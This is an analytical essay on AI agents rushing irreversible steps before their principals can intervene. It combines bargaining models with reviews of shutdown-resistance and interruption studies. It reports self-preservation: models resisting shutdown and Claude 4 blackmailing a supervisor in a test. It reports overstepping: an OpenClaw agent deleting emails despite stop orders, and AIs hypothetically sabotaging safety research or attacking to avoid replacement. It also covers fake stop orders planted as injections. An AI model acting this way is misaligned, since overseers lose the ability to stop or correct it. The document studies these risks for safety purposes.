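Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so that *B* is 10, and the owner and the agent could each secure 4 today, leaving a surplus of 2. After the technician's visit, the owner could secure 8. The shift is then 0.9 × 8 − 4, or 3.2, which is more than the surplus. The most the owner can credibly offer the agent is 2.8, so the agent acts and gets 4, even though an even split would have given each of them 5. If the owner could secure only 6 after the visit, she could offer 4.6 and the agent would wait.

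The pace of the change matters as much as its size. If her share rose from 4 to 8 in five equal steps, the shift would not exceed 0.32 in any period, and she could always offer the agent enough to wait. An owner who takes back control gradually may therefore provoke less haste than one who does it in a single evening. The model fits an agent whose only option is to work faster, provided its haste secures something the owner cannot take back, as shredding does.

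### A forged letter

A principal can also make an agent hurry by setting a date for her own decision. *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) models an agent that may forge evidence before the principal gives up waiting for real evidence. In one of its examples, a startup fakes a working prototype because its investor is about to withdraw.

To put numbers on the model, suppose the owner can rent out the empty archive room, which is worth 50 to her, or convert it into a showroom. The showroom is worth 100 if a big customer wants it and nothing otherwise, and she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the customer does. The agent gains as much as she does from a showroom but only 30 from renting out the room. Without news, she would rent it out and the agent would convert it. The chance that the customer has replied by week *t* is *t*/(*t* + 2), and both discount future gains at 4 per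 cent a week. If nobody could forge a reply, she would wait up to eight weeks for one and rent out the room if none came.

Now suppose the agent may be able to forge a yes. It would like to wait too, because a genuine no would save it from a worthless showroom, so it first plans to forge the letter at the end of week eight. But she would not believe a yes that arrived at the last minute, so the agent has to forge it a little sooner, which gives her reason to doubt slightly earlier letters as well.

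The same reasoning applies to earlier dates, back to what Boleslavsky calls a soft deadline. Between the soft deadline and week eight, the agent forges a yes at a random moment and the owner may give up at any time. She still acts on any yes she receives, because enough yeses are genuine. But on average she does no better than if she had stopped waiting at the soft deadline.

She can prevent this by binding herself to wait the full eight weeks and to accept any yes that arrives by then, however suspicious it looks. A letter forged in week eight then works as well as one forged in week four, and waiting gives the real reply more time to arrive. The agent therefore waits, because its only reason to act early was to avoid being too late.

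| Chance that the agent can forge | Earliest forgery without the promise | Value to the owner without the promise | Value with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 20% | week 4.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| 50% | week 1.8 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| 90% | at once | 50.0 | 57.8 |

The promise leaves her worse off when no reply comes in eight weeks and the agent can forge one, because she then has to build a showroom worth 40 on average when she could have let the room for 50. She will also want to break the promise but has to keep it, since a yes that arrives at the final moment is almost certainly forged. As an alternative, Boleslavsky considers letting the agent make the whole decision. With these figures, that would be worth 57.8 to her, more than keeping the decision without a promise when the chance of forgery is 50 per cent.

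The promise works because this agent gains from waiting. If it preferred to stop waiting sooner than the owner did, it would forge a letter at the time that suited it, regardless of her promise.

### AI systems that expect replacement

Software companies routinely replace old versions of their products, and an AI system with goals of its own might foresee this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that an owner has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned system, one with some goals that people do not want. If its goals overlap with hers by 40 per cent, a replacement with 80 per cent overlap is much more valuable to her. The system therefore has limited time to pursue the goals she does not share.

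They model the result as a game between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

People could instead promise never to delete such a system or change its goals. Suppose they keep the promise but still make the system work mostly for them, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The system then gets more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and people get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this depends on there being 5,000 to share. If a lone attacker could get only 3,999, no division of that amount would leave both sides better off. The AI would also have reason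 to doubt the promise, because people give something up by keeping it, and they give up more if the promise is more generous.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be useless, since after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, and both sides gain from each one, so a long series of them could become worth more than an attack. The main risk is that an AI uses its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needs to trade. To prevent this, they suggest legal restrictions such as a ban on AI systems improving their own abilities without human oversight.

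Power can also shift toward AI. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI capabilities to keep growing, which by Powell's reasoning gives people a motive to act first. A single model awaiting its successor has the same motive, because its own influence is about to end. People could be in a hurry to restrain AI in general while each model is in a hurry to act before it is replaced.

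In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny and two colleagues (2025) propose offering deals to AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors, which may not share its goals. Without a deal, its best options may be to sabotage safety research or weaken the company's security while it still can.

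Under the deal, the AI would reveal its misalignment and stop its sabotage. The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would mainly have to trust the trustees, not the developer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives a similar reason for paying misaligned AIs: those that expect people to modify or shut them down have little to lose by rebelling.

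Redwood Research regards credibility as the main obstacle. A larger offer can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly large one is suspicious. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives more reasons for an AI to doubt an offer. Developers can plant false beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents, so the AI may suspect that the offer is a test. Even if the payment is real, people may take it back, because the AI cannot legally own it. A company also cannot promise resources on behalf of its government or of humanity. People, in turn, cannot easily verify an AI's promise not to seize power.

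The same article suggests avoiding long promises where possible. People would buy things they can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment, and pay for them immediately and irreversibly. Here irreversibility protects the agent from its principal. Such a deal may suit a model that wants something small soon, but it offers less to one with ambitions for the distant future.

### Paying for restraint

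Deals of this kind may also reward threats. Suppose the archive owner pays the agent for waiting, based on how many boxes it could have shredded before Wednesday evening. With one shredder it could claim for 270 boxes, but if it first rented a second, it could claim for all 500. She would do better to base the payment on the work she assigned, which the agent cannot increase by preparing to do damage.

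The problem is harder with schemers, because the developer is partly paying for evidence of scheming. Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that really are scheming and can help, though it leaves open whether to deal with a wider group. This condition excludes bluffers, but it also means an AI with nothing to confess earns less than one that has been sabotaging its developer.

Developers could avoid this by granting those of an AI's wishes that take few resources to satisfy, whether or not it misbehaves. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that such wishes are dangerous mainly when evading the developer's control is the best way to fulfil them. Granting them unconditionally doesn't reward threats, but it leaves the developer with less to offer in a deal. It also does nothing about wishes that take many resources to satisfy.

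### Reviews, approvals, notice and compensation

Most principals will never negotiate with a schemer, but they do choose when to review work and what happens if they cancel it. The rules below apply to the one-week job from the revision-rate model, where the agent's ordinary speed is 0.95 and the owner changes her mind at a rate of 0.4 a week. They differ in when she can act on a change of mind and what the agent gets if she does.

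| Rule | Agent's best speed | Chance that she stops the job before it is finished | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can cancel at any time | 1.97 | 18% | nothing |
| She can cancel only at a review at the end of each week | 1.00 | 0% | cancelling between reviews |
| She can cancel only at random reviews, one a week on average | 1.56 | 6% | choosing when to cancel |
| The last step needs her approval, which she never gives before the end of the week | 1.00 | 33% | finishing early |
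| She must give half a week's notice | 2.00 | 0% | cancelling at short notice |
| She must give a week's notice | 1.00 | 0% | cancelling a one-week job at all |
| She refunds the agent's costs if she cancels | 1.99 | 18% | the refund |
| She pays the agent the full value of finishing if she cancels | 0.95 | 34% | the payment |

A weekly review produces little haste, but only because the agent can finish before it by working slightly faster than usual. With two reviews a week, it would have to double its speed. If reviews are random, the agent doesn't know when it must finish, so the principal sometimes catches the job unfinished, but the agent hurries to shorten the time in which a review might come. The dates also have to be truly random. If the principal holds a review whenever her lawyer calls, she can once again cancel at any time.

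#### Approval before irreversible steps

Requiring approval at a set date works better than a review because the agent cannot avoid it by finishing first. Hurrying gains the agent nothing, and the principal keeps almost the same chance of stopping the job as if it had never hurried. The rule also works if the agent doesn't trust her, since she can keep the key to the shredder. In the archive, it would cause little delay, because an agent that scans everything first would not start shredding until Friday anyway.

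The rule has greater drawbacks when finishing early is valuable, or when so many steps need approval that the principal spends her week answering questions. She also has to decide which steps the rule covers. If it covers the shredder but not the lease on the storage room, the agent can still give up the lease and make the paper expensive to keep.

Approvals should also expire. If she signs a form on Monday that allows shredding at any later time, the agent will hurry to get her signature instead of hurrying to shred. At her usual rate of revision, there is a 33 per cent chance that she has changed her mind about a week-old approval, compared with 6 per cent for one she gave yesterday.

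#### Notice periods

A short notice period makes hurrying slightly worse. As the notice lengthens from nothing to just over three days, the agent's best speed rises from 1.97 to about 2.19. The notice makes the agent more likely to collect its reward, so each hour saved is worth more to it. Longer notice slows the agent down, and it returns to its ordinary speed when the notice covers the whole job.

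If the owner had to give the archive agent two days' notice before stopping it, and gave that notice on Wednesday evening, the agent could finish shredding by Friday night. She could forbid shredding during the notice period, but then the agent would again have a reason to shred before she gave notice. Notice is therefore best for jobs such as scanning, which do little harm if completed but waste a lot of work if abandoned halfway.

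Announcing a change of rules in advance can have a similar effect, as it did on the North Carolina landowners who drained their wetlands.

#### Compensation for cancelled work

Refunding whatever the agent has spent does not slow it, because it still loses the reward if the owner cancels, and the refund makes hurrying cheaper. To remove the motive to hurry, the owner has to pay what finishing would have been worth. Salib and Goldstein note that courts usually measure damages for breach of contract in roughly this way, by the agreed price. This payment has the same effect on speed as compensation built into an agent's utility function, but the owner has to fund it.

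She then cancels only if the change is worth more to her than what she gives the agent, so full compensation can make her keep a project she would otherwise have dropped. How much she loses depends on what the agent wants. If the archive agent cares only about clearing boxes and she has a warehouse full of old newspapers, she can compensate it at little loss to herself by letting it clear those.

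The agent must also believe that she will pay. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that she will, the promise slows it only as much as a guaranteed payment of half the amount would. She could deposit the money with a third party before the work starts, as in the proposal for schemers, but then she could not use it for anything else until the job was over.

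## What language-model agents do when told to stop before they have finished

To test for hurrying, an experimenter has to change what an agent expects and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, the experimenter could give a language model the archive job several hundred times, changing the stated chance that the owner will ask to keep the remaining paper from batch to batch. If the agent hurries, its pace or the order of its steps should shift with that chance. In particular, when the owner is more likely to change her mind, the agent should shred more boxes before Wednesday evening. The shift should disappear in control runs where her new instruction cannot affect the job, for instance because it applies only to boxes that arrive next month.

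The control runs are needed because merely mentioning a change of mind could affect the agent. An agent that wants to serve its owner may take the mention as a hint that the paper matters, and leave the shredding until last.

Most published tests use a simpler method: they tell an agent to stop, then record whether it obeys. An agent that carries on may have reasons unrelated to hurrying. If its instructions don't say whether the order outranks the task, clearer instructions should solve the problem. If it doubts that the order came from someone entitled to give it, a way to check should help. If training has given it a habit of finishing whatever it starts, it will take much the same steps no matter how likely it is to be stopped.

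### Stop orders in the middle of recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, ran a very large test of this kind in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one at some point, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for a check on whether the order carried a trusted operator's digital signature. The non-compliance rate is the share of replies in which the model postponed, refused or issued more commands for the task. The researchers blocked those commands, so no work continued.

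The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three datasets, using six wordings of the order to stop and ten cutoff points per task, for a total of 63,000 trials. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs done by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The orders ranged from a plain request to stop to a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget of tokens, the units of text by which providers measure usage. They also ran a smaller test on the first two datasets, with 300 trials per model per dataset, in which the model could not verify the order.

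| Non-compliance (%) | SWE-bench, can verify | Terminal-Bench, can verify | SWE-chat, can verify | SWE-bench, cannot verify | Terminal-Bench, cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
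| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |

The table exaggerates the benefit of verification because it counts a reply that neither stopped nor did anything else, such as an empty one, as non-compliant only when the model could not verify the order. If we count every reply that failed to register a stop, the non-compliance rates on SWE-bench are 3.2 per cent with verification and 6.6 per cent without it, and those on Terminal-Bench are 9.7 and 17.3 per cent. Verification then roughly halves non-compliance on both benchmarks, but DeepSeek's rate on Terminal-Bench is much higher with verification (28.5 per cent) than without it (6.7 per cent).

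Still, doubt about the sender clearly explains some of the non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 1.8 per cent of the orders it had successfully verified and 28.7 per cent of the rest. Models chose whether to check, so checking may not have caused the gap.

A model that cannot check whether a stop order is real also has good reason to doubt it. The team planted fake stop orders in files and query results that the agents read while working. The agents should have ignored them, but Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 and Grok for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A low non-compliance rate can therefore mean that a model believes stop orders too readily.

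#### What the models gave as their reasons

Biyani and colleagues had another model label the reason each non-compliant reply gave, in the runs with verification.

| Stated reason (% of labelled replies) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
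| Agrees to stop, but uses the command for postponing | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the order as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Agents come closest to hurrying when they treat the order to stop as a deadline. Kimi, for example, responded to the token-budget order by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But such replies are very rare. The percentages imply about 15 among more than 62,000, all in response to the warning that 5 per cent of the budget was left. An agent trying to finish before its principal changed their mind would have as much reason to rush when a scheduler or a manager told it to stop, so these replies look more like responses to a shortage than to a change of mind.

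The budget warning also led to the most non-compliance when models could not verify it, at 20.6 per cent on SWE-bench and 31.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to stop 70 per cent of the time when it could not verify the warning, but always stopped when it could.

Replies in which the agent called the work nearly finished are more common, at roughly 85. In one, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it so that it could finish first, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Many users would want an agent to do this if its work was done but not yet handed in.

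Some of the failures were minor. When the order in SWE-chat was simply to stop, in 46 per cent of the labelled replies the agent agreed to stop but then used the wrong command.

In all three datasets, agents were most likely to comply with orders that cancelled the task, failing to do so between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent of the time. These low rates are weak evidence against hurrying, even though this wording most resembles an owner changing her mind, because the order also said that nobody would use the agent's changes. An agent that cared only about getting its fix accepted would have had nothing to gain by continuing.

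A model's stated reason may also differ from the cause of its behaviour, and over half the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason.

#### Earlier and later orders

An agent that gets nothing unless it finishes has more to gain from ignoring an order to stop when little work remains, because people have less time to force it to comply. It is therefore likely to disobey more often towards the end of a task.

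On SWE-bench, the rate of disobedience rises unevenly, from 0.3 per cent when the order to stop comes in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent when it comes in the last. DeepSeek's rate rises from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. The agents never describe the work as nearly finished in the first four tenths, but they do so in about 0.3 per cent of all replies in the last two. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaks at 4.5 per cent around the middle and falls to 1.9 per cent at the end. Qwen disobeyed 21.6 per cent of the earliest orders and 2.9 per cent of the latest, as it called the order suspicious less often. On SWE-chat, the rate stays between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

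In the runs without verification, agents complied less often with late stop orders than with early ones on both datasets. Between the first and last tenths, non-compliance rose from 2.3 to 10.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.8 to 22.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench, with large swings in between. Each of these figures is based on only about 210 replies.

An order's position in the recording is a poor measure of how much work is left. Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages, so an order at 0.5 arrived after half the messages. One agent may fix a bug in its first ten messages and spend the next 40 testing the fix. Another may read files for 45 messages and write the whole fix in the last five. At the halfway point, the first has almost finished and the second has hardly begun. The same position can also fall at different stages of the work for different models, because on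 the two benchmarks each model continued a recording specific to that model. Testing the prediction about remaining work would require cutting the recordings according to what the agent had achieved.

The design could not detect hurrying. It did not vary the chance of a stop, and the stop order was inserted into existing recordings, so the order could not have affected the pace of the work before it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending an order would pass their test. An archive agent that had already shredded everything when the order arrived would also pass.

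The models may also have recognised the test. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, with 1 meaning certain. Their scores averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat, the average was 0.43 before the stop order and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of real conversations.

### A shutdown announced in advance

In another test, the agent gets some warning. In a 2026 paper on incomplete tasks and shutdown resistance, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

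Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites a higher maximum from the same research, 97 per cent under an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so the effect of such an instruction seems to depend heavily on how the researchers gave it.

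Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had to collect maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. Gemini 2.5 Pro made that request at once in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. Telling the model in advance to comply raised the figure to 84 per cent. When the instructions also gave shutdown priority over everything else and told the model to keep making requests, it complied every time, even when the researchers said they would wipe it and install a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs with the clearer instructions.

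These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request as non-compliance, even a brief look around before complying. Palisade also tried clearer wording, but some resistance remained. Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tested it in its own set-up.

Instead of making the next request, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results. This is the strongest sign of hurrying here, because the model changed the order of its steps in response to the coming shutdown. In a control where the shutdown notice arrived after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time. As in the archive test's control, the shutdown could no longer affect the task.

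This is suggestive evidence, but of a very mild kind of hurrying. The user had asked for answers, and an assistant that submits what it has before a shutdown is probably doing what the user wants. The shutdown was also certain, so the test cannot show whether the behaviour varies with the probability of shutdown. The model had no reason to work faster either, because its own next request triggered the shutdown and it could take as long as it liked to submit its answers before making that request.

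Gemini may not have treated the situation as real in many runs. In a third of the non-compliant runs, its written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Fewer runs were non-compliant when Gemini had been told in advance to comply, and 89 per cent of those included the same question.

#### How much the resistance proves

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the models did follow the logic that shutdown is bad for almost any goal, but gave it less weight than an explicit order. If so, clearer instructions would fix this case but leave the same reasoning in place for others.

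One of the researchers replied that a model may think a shutdown would prevent it from completing its assigned task, or training may have made it seek to preserve itself in general. The researcher thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results, but the commenter doubted that the two were really different.

An agent can have a reason to hurry even if it doesn't care about surviving. The archive agent shreds early because it has a job to do and expects somebody to interrupt it. Evidence that these models lack a survival drive is therefore not evidence that they won't hurry. It is more reassuring that a sentence in the instructions changes their behaviour, at least when the principal thinks to include it.

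Thorstad accepts that Schlatter's results show some current systems resisting shutdown in some situations, but doubts that we can learn much from them about catastrophes. No model in the test could have caused serious harm. It was one study of one task, most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's wording eliminated it in the models they tried. Thorstad also finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

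These objections count less against the concern about hurrying than against the concern about catastrophe. An agent that poses no danger to humanity can still destroy an owner's contracts, and an instruction that says only "shred the boxes" is as unclear about priorities as the one in the maths test. But the evidence comes from a single task, which had no irreversible step that the models could bring forward.

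Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from emails that a fictional supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It tried to prevent the shutdown rather than finish its work before then, so this is not an example of hurrying.

### Orders that agents miss or forget

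Some agents carry on because they don't notice the order to stop. Munirathinam asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, to check the health of a server and write a summary. An order to halt arrived after the first or second command. In 20 trials it appeared in the output of the model's own command, and the models never mentioned it. In another 20 it appeared as a message in the conversation, and the models mentioned it every time. They did not stop in any of the 40 trials.

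After the order to stop, the models issued about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. Often they finished the job and wrote the summary before mentioning that they had been told to stop, sometimes with an apology. They seem to have completed the task out of habit. A model rushing to beat a shutdown might skip steps or go straight to the summary, but these models worked through the remaining steps much as they would have without the order.

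Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently, stopping in 16 of 20 trials in the same set-up with the order in the command output. On a separate simulated task, six models from four developers stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. A program that watched for the order and cut the agent off stopped all six models every time. Such a program protects a principal against an agent that ignores her order, but not against steps the agent took before she gave it.

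The server check was also read-only, so nothing the models did after the order could cause lasting damage. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents a framework for generating safety tests automatically, describes a more demanding test. Someone tells the agent to stop just before a queued operation, while a deadline or a nearly finished job gives it a reason to continue. The agent fails if it runs the queue or publishes its results, and passes if it only pauses, cancels, saves its progress or asks for permission to resume. This covers steps that may be hard to undo, but it only counts what the agent does after the order arrives, so an agent that published a minute earlier because it saw the order coming would pass.

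In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. Messages reproduced by Willison (2026) show that she told it to stop three times between 6.01 and 6.03 pm, while it carried on with a plan to "keep looping until we clear everything old". According to the OECD incident record *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and she had to intervene physically.

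Yue said her inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to make room, and her original instruction was lost. That would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why three later messages failed to stop it. Even so, nothing in the published messages suggests that it deleted faster, or sooner, because it expected her to object. A single incident also has no control, so nobody knows how the same agent would have treated the inbox of an owner who was happy for it to delete everything.

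### Fast finishes with nobody to outrun

Agents often finish early when no one is about to interrupt them. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined long programming and research tasks with generous time limits. On one set of tasks, AutoLab, agents ended 65.6 per cent of runs themselves, after using a median of 32 per cent of the budget. On another, FrontierSWE, 77.4 per cent of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, after a median of 53 per cent of the allotted time.

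Agents seem to treat handing in work as a signal to stop. A lack of further improvement did not explain why they stopped. Once the analysis accounted for how recently an agent had submitted something, recent improvement no longer predicted when it would stop. On the two sets of tasks, the last submission before stopping was the agent's best so far only 26 and 30 per cent of the time, compared with 47 and 44 per cent for earlier submissions in the same runs. If an agent finished a 20-hour job in ten hours and its principal was known for changing her mind, an observer could easily think the agent had hurried.

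Telling an agent that it has plenty of time may not help. In O'Reilly's *My AI kept pushing me to ship so I asked it why*, a developer describes using Claude to coordinate work on an open-source project. The developer set the schedule alone, had no deadline, and wanted every outstanding fix in the current release before moving on. Claude had this information and still pushed for a release. An agent that hurries to avoid interruption should slow down when it has evidence that nothing will interrupt it. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that Claude pushed out of habit rather than to avoid interruption.

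### Pace before an expected revision

In published experiments, no one appears to have told language-model agents how likely their instructions were to be revised and then measured how fast the agents worked or which steps they took first. The closest studies each include part of this design.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had models play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate with the other or betray it, and varied the stated chance that each round would be the last. When that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini became less forgiving. For example, after betraying a cooperative partner, it went back to cooperating 12.8 per cent of the time instead of 20.2. At 75 per cent it always betrayed. OpenAI's models, by contrast, became more forgiving between 10 and 25 per cent. A stated risk of ending can therefore change what a model does beforehand,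 but the game measured cooperation and had no task to finish early.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured when models make an irreversible choice. Eight models played a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a reward of 1 and end the game, or wait. Waiting to the end earned a reward of 2. Nobody was going to interrupt, so taking the reward early was always a mistake, yet models did it in 17.6 per cent of 84,540 runs. The researchers used methods from medical survival studies to track the chance that a model would give in at each step.

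A small change would turn this into a test of hurrying. Suppose the instructions say that at each step there is a chance *p* that someone will end the game and the model will get nothing. Waiting all 20 steps is then worth

2(1 − *p*)²⁰.

At a risk of 1 per cent a step, the expected reward for waiting is about 1.64, so a model that maximises its expected reward waits. At 5 per cent it is 0.72, so the model takes the smaller reward at once. The model's choice changes at about 3.4 per cent. In the control runs, the model still gets the full 2 if someone ends the game, so the risk gives it no reason to take the smaller reward. Models that take the smaller reward early out of habit or confusion should do so about equally often in every version.

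That would test whether models respond to the risk, but not whether they would act against a principal's interests, because nobody loses anything when a model eats an imaginary marshmallow. Testing that requires a scenario like the archive, with an irreversible step that the owner might not want taken. If models shredded early in 10 per cent of runs with no risk and 30 per cent of runs with high risk, about 60 runs of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference.

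The order of an agent's steps would be easier to interpret than its speed. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, notes that agents keep failing at tasks involving time even when they have timestamps. An agent that cannot judge how long its work takes may be unable to speed up on purpose, but it can still choose the order of its steps, such as running the shredder before the scanner has finished. Tests with a known deadline, such as the timed negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), are relevant to whether agents can keep track of time, but they don't include a principal who may change her mind.

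## What agents do when instructions change or time runs short

A principal often changes a job without ending it. Suppose the archive owner tells the agent on Wednesday evening to continue scanning but keep the remaining paper, then finds the shredder running on Thursday morning. The agent may have missed her message or doubted that it came from her. It may have accepted the new instruction but left the shredder on a timer. Or it may have understood the instruction and kept shredding because it still aimed to empty the boxes.

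Of these agents, only the one that still wants the boxes empty had a reason to shred early on Tuesday, before she could stop it. Repeating the message or proving she sent it would not change its behaviour.

### Changes of mind during web tasks

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They rewrote each task so that the user's first request left out a detail, contained a mistake or imposed an unnecessary condition. The user then sent an update correcting the request partway through, usually after the agent had taken 60 per cent as many actions as it took in an earlier run with only the first request. In comparison runs, the user never sent the update, but the researchers still scored the agent on what the user really wanted.

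| Success without the update → with it (%) | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

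The middle column is the most informative, because an agent that ignored the correction would almost always fail. Opus succeeded in 54 per cent of these tasks, so it must have noticed and used the correction at least that often. Some of the tasks it failed may have been too difficult for it even with the right request from the start, so nobody can tell how many failures the change of mind caused without running the tasks that way too.

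When the user corrected a mistake, Opus took an average of 12.0 actions, compared with 16.3 in runs without the correction. The uncorrected agent was often looking for something that wasn't there, so the difference doesn't show that changing course saves work. When the user added a detail, the number of actions hardly changed, but Haiku wrote 44 per cent more text and Opus 8 per cent more. About nine-tenths of Haiku's extra text came from tasks it failed with or without the added detail.

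Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. The agent received the new instruction but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported the times for the wrong trip.

Opus showed no sign of resisting updates more when it had already done most of the work, as an agent attached to its old task might. It succeeded 47 per cent of the time when the update came a fifth of the way through, and 57 per cent at four-fifths. Sonnet's rate fell slightly, from 47 to 42 per cent. But these updates seem to have mostly added details, which rarely conflict with the original request.

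Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models cope worse with late changes, but the evidence for this is unreliable. Their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website from the 40 per cent point onwards, and so are those for Qwen and Mistral at the 80 per cent point, which looks like a copying error.

Several changes in a row were harder to handle. After three updates of mixed kinds, Opus succeeded in 42 per cent of tasks and Mistral in 14 per cent. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three updates than with two, even though the third contained information it needed.

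### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, come closer to separating the possible causes. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on mathematics and programming problems. In one set of tests, they changed a fact in the problem, let the model work on the altered version, and then inserted a correction into its working. For example, a jury's scores might start at 0 in the altered problem and at 1 in the correction.

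Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late, even though the models had usually noticed it. In one example, the model quoted the correction, compared it with the original problem, and went back and forth over which was right. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. They attribute roughly 80 per cent of the errors to self-doubt when the correction arrived 30 per cent of the way through. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

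They then added a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems. Doubt about the correction is the better explanation there, because a model that preferred the old problem would have had no reason to switch on learning that the correction was genuine. The sentence helped less on harder mathematics and on programming, where the models may still have had doubts or may have struggled to rework a long solution.

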